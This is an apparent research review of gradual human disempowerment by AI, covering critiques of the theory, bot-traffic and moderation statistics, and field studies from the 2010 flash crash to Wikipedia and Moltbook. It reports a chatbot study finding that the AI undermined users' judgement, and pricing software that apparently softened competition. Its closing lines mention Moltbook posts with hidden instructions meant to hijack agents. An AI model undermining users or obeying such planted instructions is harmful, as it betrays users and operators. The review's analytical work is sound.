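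Kulveit and colleagues add that this could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) had already made a related formal argument that AI can follow people's intentions and still reduce their control over the world. For example, the hammer-making robots do exactly what their owner wants, but they also leave the owner living in a town where nobody has a job, which the owner never wanted.

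### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence economies, cultures and states have on one another can do harm as easily as it can keep each in check. Governments can regulate companies that stop serving people, and public opinion can force failing governments to change, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes. Solving one problem can also create another. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state even though it no longer depended on them.

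This reply shows only that checks and balances can fail. Many governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising and smoking in public places, despite the industry's efforts. Kulveit and colleagues also need to show that AI would weaken all the checks at about the same time. They argue that it would because companies, states and individuals each have their own reasons to adopt AI. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how fast each of them would lose the ability to correct the others.

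Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this scenario hardly fight back, and argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest. Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded protective rules on AI during a strike in 2023. The criticism is slightly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight, and say intervention is still possible. But they expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because companies would have strong reasons to get round them.

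Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down. But if millions of people lost their jobs before the police and army had automated, soldiers could still refuse to fire on them. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. But Jedlička also accepts that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a bloc that defends it. Resistance makes a smooth decline in human power less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that people keep power.

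Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and in different ways. Responding to a similar point, Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries which hold back might fall behind, so that the most powerful economies would be the ones where people had the least influence. The disagreement depends mainly on how much a rich country would lose by using somewhat less AI than its rivals, which could range from a little growth to a war.

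### From models to measurements

Neither the coalition model nor the argument about dependence can show that people are losing power now. Researchers can use the coalition model to work out what to count, but they would have to study real banks to find out whether any has a panel like the invented one.

Moon and Boudreaux's model contains an end state, and they give reasons to fear that it would be permanent, but they have not observed a society that reached it. Readers can easily mistake a model's result for an observation. In The Washington Stand's *When the Machine Decides* (2026), the commentator Robert Maginnis calls it RAND's "most sobering finding" that the loss can become permanent.

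Simulations have the same limitation. *When artificial agents begin to outperform us* describes an artificial society of agents that cooperate, compete and adapt under stress. The simulation's designer saw a pattern suggesting that human agency shrinks as artificial agents become more capable. A simulation can reveal unexpected consequences of its rules, but a real society might follow different rules.

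Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how wide an AI's authority is. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" that would assess each new model's likely effect on human decision-making. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. A low override rate alone wouldn't show who has the real authority, just as the loan officer's high rate of agreement with the score doesn't.

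Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, to measure how often the AI undermined users' own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. It reported that the potential for this appeared to be increasing. This is empirical evidence about individual users, whereas the coalition model concerns groups. The two kinds of disempowerment can occur independently, since a machine might take over a panel whose members had never used a chatbot, and heavy reliance on chatbots might not give any machine a say in public decisions.

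### Choices that citizens can't hand over

Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other remedies, giving people AI delegates that would argue for their interests and keep up with faster machines. If each citizen had a delegate that voted exactly as the citizen would have, every election would have the same result, so anyone who values democracy only for its results would have no reason to object.

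Lazar and Cuéllar disagree in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that citizens cannot outsource setting the agenda, forming a collective will, or making the definitive choice without undermining what makes these functions worthwhile. Democracy, they say, is partly a way for people to work out what they want. By taking part, people learn from experience, show their commitment, and reduce the risk that an intermediary will dilute their aims. A delegate that predicted everyone's vote would therefore skip the process that would have changed some people's minds.

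Lazar and Cuéllar accept some delegation. They agree that governments need expertise and a division of labour, and that citizens reasonably differ in how much they want to take part. They also think AI agents could help people understand complicated issues, detect manipulation and organise against powerful companies or governments. But it is hard to decide where help becomes control. An agent that summarises 20 proposals may be useful, but if it leaves out 18 of them, it has set much of the agenda.

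*The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) raises a similar worry about citizens' initiatives, in which members of the public propose laws. AI can draft the proposal, help mobilise supporters and tailor the arguments to each voter, which makes initiatives cheaper and more frequent. It may also reduce deliberation and weaken the civic groups that used to do this work. Only people would vote on such an initiative, so every decisive coalition would still be human, even if few voters had discussed the proposal with anyone.

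## Counts and surveys of machine activity and machine decisions

Moon and Boudreaux's measures require counting decisions and recording who made each one, but few such counts exist. Web traffic is much easier to count, and in 2026 traffic counts led to the headline that machines now outnumber people online.

IBM's *The web’s top user?* reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, posted on June 3 that bots had overtaken people sooner than he had predicted. Cloudflare's network carries the traffic of more than a fifth of the web. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, Cloudflare found that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages. She also cites Thales, a French technology group, which put bots at 53% of traffic in 2025 and dates the crossover earlier than Cloudflare does. An analyst she interviewed said there is no standard measure because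 no company can see the whole web.

### Page requests, all requests and the "first time"

A request is a message that asks a server for a file. Someone who opens a bakery's menu page might send 31 requests, one for the page and 30 for photos, fonts and scripts. A crawler, a bot that goes from page to page copying what it finds, may request only the page. If one person and one crawler visit the menu, the crawler makes half of the page requests but only about 3% of all requests.

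Cloudflare's 57.5% covers only page requests. When every kind of file is counted, bots made 34.8% of requests on the same network in the same month, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which republishes Cloudflare's data. Page requests are arguably the better guide to who is reading the web, since a person who opens a page with 30 photographs is counted only once. But Prince wrote of "human traffic online", which most people would take to mean all traffic.

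The claim that bots made most requests for the first time in June 2026 is harder to defend. Belson (2025), in *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*, divides Cloudflare's page requests among people, AI bots, Google's crawler and other bots. At the start of 2025, the other bots alone made half of the requests, seven percentage points more than people did. People therefore made about 43% and bots of all kinds about 57%, almost exactly the share that Prince announced 17 months later. By December 2, people's share had risen to 47%. Cloudflare may have changed how it sorts traffic in between, but its figures don't show a shift from a human majority to a bot majority in June 2026.

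Older figures make the crossover look even less like a single event. Imperva's *Bot traffic is up to 61.5% of all website traffic* (2013) covered 1.45 billion visits to 20,000 sites over 90 days. Imperva is now part of Thales, whose *Bad Bot Report* (2026) charts traffic from 2015, when people made up 54%. Their share rose to 63% in 2019, then fell to 50% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Thales describes this as a steady decline, which is true only since 2019. Osmonbekov gives 2023 as Thales's date for the crossover, but the chart shows an even split that year and its first bot majority in 2024.

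Bots' share of web traffic has probably grown recently. On Cloudflare's network, it rose from 30.1% of all requests in the third quarter of 2025 to 35.5% a year later. Some of that increase may come from how bots are counted, though. TechnologyChecker found that the daily share rose from about 33% to nearly 40% within September 2026, and thought Cloudflare was more likely to have changed its classification than to have seen a sudden wave of new bots.

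### Most AI traffic is copying

Even a perfect count of requests would be a poor measure of decisions. When a lender's program fetches the baker's credit record and refuses the loan, a single request has helped decide something that matters to the baker. A crawler that copies 10,000 recipes sends 10,000 requests, but its choices about which page to visit next rarely affect anyone. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as any non-human traffic, which covers both programs, along with search engines and attackers trying stolen passwords.

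Requests also multiply when a machine looks something up for a person. In a podcast discussion that IBM wrote up, one of its researchers said that a question put to a research agent can set off some 20 searches. A person with the same question might have opened three pages, so using an agent replaces three human page visits with 20 bot searches, even though the person may go on to make the same choice.

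AI systems account for a small part of bot traffic. Belson found that AI bots made an average of 4.2% of page requests in 2025. That figure excludes Google's crawler, which gathers pages both for search and for training AI and made another 4.5%.

HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, divides AI web traffic into three kinds in *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). Training crawlers collect material in bulk for building models, scrapers fetch current information such as prices to answer users' questions, and agents move around sites, fill in forms and buy things. In December 2025, training crawlers accounted for 74% of AI traffic, scrapers for 24% and agents for 1.7%.

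Agent traffic had grown by 7,851% in a year, or nearly 80-fold, but from almost nothing. Over the year, 77% of agents' activity was on product and search pages and 2.3% was on checkout pages. If that pattern held in December, about 1,700 of every 100,000 requests from AI systems came from agents, and about 39 of those were for a checkout page. HUMAN Security treats the checkout visits as purchases made without direct human involvement. A log of page visits can't establish that, because customers may have chosen the product themselves and told the agent to pay for it, or may have approved the basket just before checkout.

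The count of agents could also be much too low. Osmonbekov points out that detection systems catch programs that identify themselves or match a known pattern, while an agent working through an ordinary browser can pass for a person. She also cites a University of Bamberg study in which such systems made the opposite mistake, obstructing 7% to 15% of real traffic. Some bots use the names of well-known AI services because websites often let those services in. HUMAN Security found that many requests labelled as coming from ChatGPT and other such services had come from somewhere else.

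Money might be a better unit than requests. The research firm PitchBook estimates that AI agents could plausibly take on about $20 trillion of work and are doing about 1% of it, or $200 billion, as Osmonbekov reports. The start-up Forsy estimates that agents produce $36 billion of economic value a year. The two firms are measuring different things, but their figures differ by a factor of more than five, which suggests that nobody has a good estimate yet.

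### The firms that count bots also sell protection from them

Every large traffic count here comes from a company that sells ways to detect or block bots. Thales and HUMAN Security sell bot detection. Cloudflare sells website owners the means to block AI crawlers, and wants to run a market where AI companies pay for what they copy. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear argue for that market in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, and take some of their data from a presentation to Cloudflare's investors. They write that "agent traffic crossed a historic threshold", but the figure they give, more than half of all traffic, includes bots of every kind. In the same post, they report that training made up 52% of the crawling whose purpose Cloudflare could identify. Requests made on behalf of a user were 2.6% of AI crawling in June, according to TechnologyChecker.

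The flyingpenguin blog post *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* accuses Prince of picking the page-only figure to sell his pay-to-crawl product. The post is right that the figure for all traffic was available on the same dashboard and that agents are too few to have caused the jump. But "lying" is too strong, since the page-only figure is real and has a reasonable use.

Thales reports that the AI bot requests it blocked rose from 2 million to 25 million a day in 2025. It notes in a footnote that it expanded its coverage of AI bots that year, so an unknown part of the increase comes from the wider coverage. Thales also warns that its tools can't see most AI-driven automation. That could well be true, but customers can't check it, and Thales has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells security products.

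A number isn't wrong just because a seller benefits from it. Here, the sellers' own tables weaken the claims in their headlines, which is some reason to trust the tables.

### Machine-written text and code

Text and software are closer to decisions than traffic is, because whoever writes something chooses the words. But a published article doesn't reliably show whether a person or a machine wrote it, so researchers depend on detectors, programs that guess from the style, to estimate how much of the web machines have written.

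A detector's mistakes can badly distort an estimate of how many articles machines wrote. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of the articles that people wrote and misses 10% of those that machines wrote. If machines wrote 2% of the articles in a sample, it will flag 6.7% of the sample, more than three times the true share. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then dividing by one minus the sum of the two error rates. If the detector flags 22% of articles, the corrected share is (0.22 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 20%.

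The correction is only as accurate as the error rates, which go out of date. If the detector misses 40% of articles written by newer models, the same 22% implies a true share of 31%. Any published figure for machine-written text needs both error rates beside it, measured on current models and on the kind of text in the sample. Articles that a person drafted and a machine polished are a further problem, because neither "human-written" nor "machine-written" is a correct label for them.

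A company can log the code its AI tools insert, so it doesn't have to guess from style which code they wrote. Narayanan's statement that AI now writes most code could be right and still leave open who makes the decisions. An AI tool that writes a loan program to a detailed specification decides very little. But if the specification only requires the program to refuse risky applicants, and the tool sets a minimum score of 600 that nobody at the bank questions, the tool has decided to refuse everyone who scores 590. A count of lines gives every line equal weight, even though one line can matter more than the other 50,000.

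### The EU's register of moderation decisions

One very large public database counts decisions. The Digital Services Act, a European Union law, requires online platforms to tell users when and why they remove or restrict something the user posted, and to send each explanation, called a statement of reasons, to the database. Each statement covers one action against one user, such as taking down a video or suspending an account, and records whether software detected the problem and whether software made the decision. Those two fields roughly separate programs that advise or filter from programs that decide.

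In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. By the platforms' own account, then, about 9 million decisions a day, or 105 every second, took effect without a person judging the case. This is more direct evidence that machines take part in decision networks than any of the traffic figures.

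The total also omits many machine decisions. Platforms file a statement only when they restrict something, so the total excludes a program's decision to leave up a post it has examined. It also excludes cases where a ranking algorithm puts one lawful video ahead of another, which was Harari's main example of machine choice.

Programs may wrongly leave up many posts. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the performance figures that eight large platforms publish for their automated moderation. Facebook's systems had an accuracy of 1.00 but a recall of 0.52, meaning that they caught 52% of the content they should have caught. Both figures can be correct because most posts are harmless. If 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, a system that misses 480 of them and wrongly flags 22 others is still right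 99.95% of the time. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for advertisements, a difference large enough to suggest that it calculated the two in different ways.

### Labels that disagree with the platforms' own reports

The 43% figure depends on platforms labelling their decisions correctly. Trujillo and colleagues tested whether they did so in the second half of 2025 by comparing all 630 million statements from the eight platforms with the summary reports that the same companies must publish for that period. The EU had just standardised those reports, which should have made the comparison easy.

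TikTok labelled 91% of its statements fully automated. Meta's Facebook and Instagram filed 237 million statements and labelled none fully automated, though Meta's reports describe extensive automated moderation. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions partially automated, while its report gave very high levels of fully automated moderation. X labelled nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, yet it had dealt with practically every item they covered on the day the user posted it, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible for a fully manual process.

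Meta describes the same work differently in its statements and its reports, which is stronger evidence that its labels are wrong than the number of statements it files. Volume alone doesn't show an error. Meta filed about 1.3 million statements a day, and at 30 seconds each, about 1,350 reviewers working eight-hour shifts could handle them, which Meta could afford. The discrepancy may have an innocent cause. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the statements and the reports, and they note that the EU has not defined full, partial and no automation clearly enough for platforms to apply the labels consistently. For example, one company may call a decision partly automated because an employee wrote the rule, while another may do so only if an employee looked at the post.

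They also compared the number of actions. The table covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. These actions make up most moderation. The two columns should match.

| Platform | Actions in the EU database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
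| Pinterest | 168.6 | 184.3 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 49.0 | 48.3 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.2 | 30.0 |
| Snapchat | 0.7 | 19.8 |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| X | none | 20.9 |

In total, the reports describe about 794 million of these actions and the database about 625 million. Since the database opened, X has sent it statements only about illegal content, so the 20.9 million actions X took under its own terms are missing.

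YouTube's two counts of actions against advertisements are almost identical, but the proportions it attributes to automation are far apart. Trujillo and colleagues measure the gap with Cohen's *h*, a statistic that runs from 0 for equal proportions to about 3.14 for the widest possible difference. For YouTube's advertisements it is 1.5, about the same as the difference between 100% and 54%. The researchers counted partly automated decisions in the database as automated, so disagreement over what counts as "fully" automated can't explain the gap.

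The database and TikTok's own report differ by 90 million in their counts of TikTok's actions, but they give similar proportions for automation. TikTok reports that software alone made about 154 million restrictions in six months. This is good evidence for Harari's claim that machines take part, even though TikTok's filing is late and incomplete.

### How much one company can move the total

The 43% is an average over statements, so each platform influences it in proportion to the number of statements it files. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) criticise a study of the database's first 60 days for pooling all the platforms when TikTok had supplied more than 60% of the data. By the second half of 2025, TikTok's share of the statements from the eight large social media platforms had fallen to 27%.

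Even so, one company's labeling habits can greatly affect the total. TikTok's fully automated decisions make up 24% of all the statements in the 2026 audit. If Meta put the same label on 91% of its own statements, the share of fully automated decisions among the eight platforms would rise by 34 percentage points, with no change in what moderators or programs do.

The effect on the whole database is harder to work out because most of its statements come from other platforms. The eight platforms filed 630 million statements in half a year, about a sixth of the 3.8 billion that the Commission counted over a similar period in 2026. Online marketplaces probably file much of the rest, since two of the three violations that platforms report most often are unsafe or prohibited products and missing consumer information.

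Suppose one marketplace filed a billion of the 3.8 billion statements. The fully automated share of everyone else's statements would be 23% if the marketplace labelled all of its own that way, and 58% if it labelled none that way. A reader who sees only the overall 43% can't tell these cases apart. The Commission could remove most of the doubt by publishing each large filer's figure beside the total.

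The database is also a poor measure of growth, because a change in what a platform files alters the series as much as a change in what its machines do. The earlier audit found 353 million statements from the same eight platforms in the first 100 days, or 3.5 million a day. In the second half of 2025 they filed 3.4 million a day. The total shows no surge in automated moderation, but individual platforms' filings changed greatly in opposite directions. Pinterest went from about half a statement per monthly user to two, while TikTok's share more than halved.

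The timing of filings adds more noise. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days of the half-year, then filed with a median delay of 31 days. TikTok's median delay was nearly 18 days, and it filed nothing on 36 days. A total for "the last 180 days" therefore partly reflects when companies filed.

It isn't clear how many people these decisions affect. Platforms must also report their average monthly users, excluding bots. YouTube reported 47 million in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even after Trujillo and colleagues added every Dutch business and a month's foreign tourists to the population, YouTube's figure was 65% too high.

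### What financial firms say about themselves

Banks and insurers do not publicly report when a program refuses a loan, so the evidence on finance comes from surveys. A Cambridge survey published in 2026 covered 628 financial firms, technology vendors and regulators. Among the industry respondents, 52% were piloting or using AI agents.

The 52% would include a bank where six employees are trying out an agent that drafts meeting notes, as well as one whose agents move money. Piloting is also different from using, since companies often abandon pilots. The result shows that interest in agents is widespread in finance, but not how many firms have given an agent a choice that affects a customer.

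An older survey covered decisions more directly. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK, asked firms how they used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey predates the recent spread of agents, so the 2% is out of date. It also isn't comparable with the Cambridge figure of 52% from two years later, because it is a share of uses and the Cambridge figure is a share of respondents.

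A small share of AI uses can account for a large share of decisions. Suppose a bank has 50 uses of AI, and only one, which blocks suspicious card payments, is fully autonomous. If that one decides on a million payments a day and the other 49 handle 10,000 cases between them, 2% of the bank's uses make 99% of its machine-assisted decisions. The EU database has the opposite problem because it counts decisions without measuring what is at stake in them. It records one statement whether a platform removes a duplicate advertisement or closes the account a family business sells through.

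Firms also tend to answer surveys according to their own rules about who decides. The baker's bank would report a human decision even if the officer always follows the score. The 53% of uses that firms described as partly automated could therefore range from careful human judgement to routine signing. A regulator could narrow that range by asking, for each use, how many cases the system handled last month, how long a person spent on a typical case, and how often that person changed the result.

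## Field studies of networks that people and machines share

Field studies look at networks that are already running and try to compare what happened with the machine to what would have happened without it. A bank that hasn't made this comparison could answer all of a regulator's questions about its lending program and still not know whether the program had changed who gets a loan.

In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways machines can change what a group does. An online auction can illustrate them. Some bidders use "sniping" programs, which bid in the last seconds.

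- Machines act differently from people. A sniping program bids later than most people would, which can change who wins even if nobody knows it is there.
- People treat machines differently, and machines also deal with one another. People who know that they face a program tend to cooperate with it less and exploit it more.
- Machines change how people treat one another. Bidders who suspect that a site is full of programs may bid differently against a rival who is in fact a person.

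Effects on how people treat one another are the hardest to measure because they extend to people who have never interacted with a machine. If a researcher compares bidders who lost to a program with other bidders on the same site, suspicion may have changed both groups, and the comparison would then understate the machines' effect. The review illustrates its framework with selected examples and isn't a systematic search of the literature, so it can't show how common each kind of effect is.

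### Fast traders and the flash crash

High-frequency trading firms use programs that buy and sell in large volumes within fractions of a second. Many of these programs buy from someone who wants to sell now and sell to someone who arrives a moment later. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues' review, this generally makes trading cheaper and steadies prices over short periods. But the programs tend to react to the same information in similar ways, so many of them can sell at once.

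On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, which the US securities regulator wrote with its counterpart for futures markets. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, add an analysis of the trading records. Together they give this sequence, in New York time:

1. The main share indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
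2. Fast traders and other buyers took the contracts at first. Some traders bought the futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
3. Fast traders bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes, according to Kirilenko and colleagues' 2014 draft, and then some of them began to sell aggressively.
4. Many of those contracts went to other fast traders. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, fast traders made about 49% of all trades by volume, more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings changed by only about 200.
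5. By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices then steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini had almost recovered.

The selling program sold in proportion to trading volume, which was a poor rule for these conditions. High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but here much of it came from the same contracts being traded back and forth. The program would therefore have sold faster as real buyers disappeared. People had decided to sell and left only the timing to the program. A human broker with the same order might have waited once the price began to fall.

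Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. The records didn't identify fast traders, so the researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. Among the accounts that traded often but held very little at any time, they classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. They based this classification only on the three earlier days, so that an account's behaviour during the crash couldn't affect its label. On those earlier days, the 16 accounts did about 34% of all trading.

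The fast traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, which was very small compared with an order for 75,000. Their trading also followed price changes in much the same way during the fall as on the days before. This is good evidence that they didn't start the crash.

It is harder to show that fast traders made the crash worse. The 2014 draft concludes that they did, while the 2017 version omits that conclusion and stresses that their trading pattern did not change. Both could be right, because the same pattern can do little harm on a calm day and a lot in a panic. In an example from the draft, buyers want only 100 more contracts at a price of 1,000. Fast traders sell those 100 contracts and immediately offer to buy 100 at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy back at the lower price and make $1,250 between them. Usually this brings a small price change forward by a few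 milliseconds, but in a falling market it can happen at one price after another.

Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from the link between trading and prices, since each affects the other. They also had no similar market without fast traders for comparison. The five-second pause in trading comes closest to a test. The E-mini stopped falling as soon as trading resumed, which suggests that speed was part of the problem, but buyers might have returned at that price anyway. Other researchers put more weight on a possible breakdown in the usual link between the prices of the E-mini and of a fund that tracks the same index. Further work on the fast traders became difficult because, according to the draft, the futures regulator cut off academics' access to the data after the first results came out.

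### Petrol stations with pricing software

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compares petrol stations across many local markets in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017 and a disclosure law gives researchers detailed price data. The software learns from past prices and sales, and its developers say that most customers let it set prices without human intervention. If so, the software is a participant in the sense used here.

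No public list shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four, explain the method in a shorter article with the same title. They looked for sudden changes in four things:

- how many times a day a station changed its price
- how quickly it reacted to competitors
- how it responded to jumps in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

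For each station, the researchers found the week when each of the four measures changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of those weeks fell within a month of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was arriving. The test will have misclassified some stations. For example, a new manager who checked prices all day could have been mistaken for software.

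Adopters may also differ from other stations. If an owner buys the software because a new housing estate is bringing in customers, margins might have risen without the software. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often help to pay for new technology. A national brand is unlikely to choose its software because of one housing estate, so this method removes much of the problem. It would not help if the brands that promoted the software also changed something else that summer, such as their loyalty schemes.

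Overall, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, but stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, to almost 40% above those in places where none had. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues looked at markets with exactly two stations and found no change when one adopted and a 28% rise when both did. The margin is a small part of the price of petrol. If a station buys at €1.50 a litre and sells at €1.58, a 40% higher margin adds about three cents.

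The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had simply been better at predicting what drivers would pay, a station with no rivals should have gained too. Clark and Ershov also report that, where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station has little reason to cut its price if its competitor matches the cut before it attracts customers.

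This is much stronger evidence that machines change outcomes than the flash crash provides. It also shows that the effect of one machine can depend on whether it competes with another. But the researchers don't know which software each station used. Two rivals may have bought the same product, which could then use data from both to coordinate their prices. Or two separate programs may have learned not to undercut each other. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities take a census of the software to find out. They know of no direct evidence that any software firm or petrol brand broke the rules.

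### Wikipedia's bots and their supposed fights

Bots are unusually easy to study on Wikipedia because their operators must get approval for a specific task and use a labelled account, so researchers can tell which editors are programs. Bots correct spelling, undo vandalism, greet newcomers and link articles across languages. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) report in *Even Good Bots Fight* that bots usually made up less than 0.1% of editors but made about 15% of all edits in 2014. In some smaller language editions, they made more than half.

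The same study examined every edit to 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010 and counted reverts, edits that restore an earlier version of an article. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the ten years, while the average person reverted other people three times. Some pairs of bots undid each other's work for years. The researchers concluded that even simple, helpful bots could keep reverting each other for long periods to no purpose, probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

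The figure of 105 is less striking than it looks because bots make far more edits than people do. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that reverts were a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. A bigger problem is that a revert is not always a disagreement.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, examined what bots were doing when they undid each other's edits. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. Wikipedia had just moved the links between its language editions into a central database, so the old links inside each article were redundant, and Addbot's owner had permission to delete them. Someone who only counted reverts would have mistaken this cleanup for conflict.

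Geiger and Halfaker sorted 15 years of bot-bot reverts in seven languages, using the short notes that editors attach to their edits. Most were routine maintenance. To find possible fights, they kept only cases where two bots had reverted each other's edits more than once on the same page, each time within 180 days. After they removed the routine tasks, about 3,000 reverts remained, or 0.5% of the total. Their most cautious estimate of real conflict was no more than 4%. The earlier researchers had already traced most of the reverts to bots that maintained links between languages, and expected the trouble to have ended after the 2013 change.

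Some of the conflicts were real. Russbot and Cydebot, for example, had the same goal but followed different procedures for sorting articles into categories. Wikipedians had already noticed and dealt with every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. Geiger and Halfaker therefore argue that researchers should study a bot and its developer as a single unit. This makes sense for explaining why a conflict started or stopped, but it can hide who makes each selection. Addbot's owner supervised it well but did not pick 146,614 edits one by one, so Addbot was also a participant.

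Neither study compares Wikipedia with and without bots, so neither can show how much difference the bots make. Tsvetkova and colleagues' 2024 review describes an accident that came closer to such a comparison. When ClueBot NG, a bot that removes vandalism, went down, people and other programs eventually cleared the backlog, but more slowly than usual. The outage was unplanned, so it was unlikely to have coincided with an unusual amount of vandalism, and the bot's absence probably caused the delay.

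### Bots on social media

Many bots on Twitter, now X, pretend to be people. The 2024 review, the source for all the social media findings here, cites estimates that 9% to 15% of Twitter's users were bots. People rarely contacted them. About 76% of interactions were between people, 19% were bots contacting people, 3% were people contacting bots and 2% were between bots. Bots also had fewer friends and followers than people did.

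Bots can help spread a story without persuading anyone directly. When hundreds of bots repeat a post, it looks popular, and the platform's recommendation system may show it to more people. Bots also reply to well-connected users. If one of those users passes a story to 100,000 followers, the followers get it from someone they chose to follow and may never see the bot. People still do much of the spreading. Bots linked equally to true and false stories from low-credibility sites, but people preferred the false ones.

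Researchers cannot easily tell how much of this spread the bots caused. They can show that bots shared a story before it became popular, but the story might have spread anyway. Bots also become more active around controversial political events, so an argument may attract bots rather than result from them. Tsvetkova and colleagues write that bots increased polarisation around the 2016 American election, the Brexit referendum and the 2017 Catalan referendum. Patterns of sharing alone are weak evidence that bots had this effect.

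Experiments on live platforms can avoid this problem because the researchers decide when a bot acts. The review cites several, including experiments with bots that promoted opposing political views and bots that traded in cryptocurrency markets. These experiments raise an ethical difficulty because the people they affect usually haven't agreed to take part.

Detection is also unreliable. A fully automatic account, a hacked account and a person running several false accounts can all look alike, and bot makers adapt as detectors improve. As with web traffic, researchers may overlook the most convincing bots or blame bots for things that very active people did. Language models have probably made convincing bots cheaper to make since most of this research was done.

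Reddit, a discussion site, has many bots that don't hide what they are. Its moderators use one called Automod to enforce each community's rules. Automod handles menial tasks, but it doesn't necessarily save the moderators work, because they have to keep updating it and answer messages from users it has banned by mistake.

### Moltbook and other networks of AI agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a site like Reddit but meant for AI agents, which post, comment and vote. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), a study of the site's first eight months, found explosive growth for a few weeks and then a slow decline. It also found that a significant share of registered accounts were inactive or not autonomous.

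*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) covers the network's first three and a half days. A few accounts were extremely active, and the average chain of contacts between two accounts was about three steps long. Human networks have similar features, but so do many networks that don't involve people. The conversations were shallow, and agents rarely returned one another's attention.

Much of the public interest in Moltbook came from agents that seemed to discuss their own consciousness. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the regularity of agents' posts to try to identify which ones had people behind them. An agent running on a timer might post every 30 minutes, while a person might prompt an agent five times in an evening and then stop. The study checked this method using an unplanned reset of agents' access to Moltbook. Owners had to notice the reset and log their agents back in,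 which affected the agents on timers and those prompted by people differently. The study concluded that the talk of AI consciousness had come from agents with clear signs of human involvement.

Posting times can show whether someone is prompting an agent, but not who chose what it talks about. An owner could tell an agent to argue that it is conscious, then leave it to post on a timer. *When Agents Talk* (2026) stresses that owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, style and topics, although some leave it more freedom than others. The study also found people running spam campaigns after getting past the site's checks. Some of their posts contained hidden instructions meant to take control of any agent that read them.

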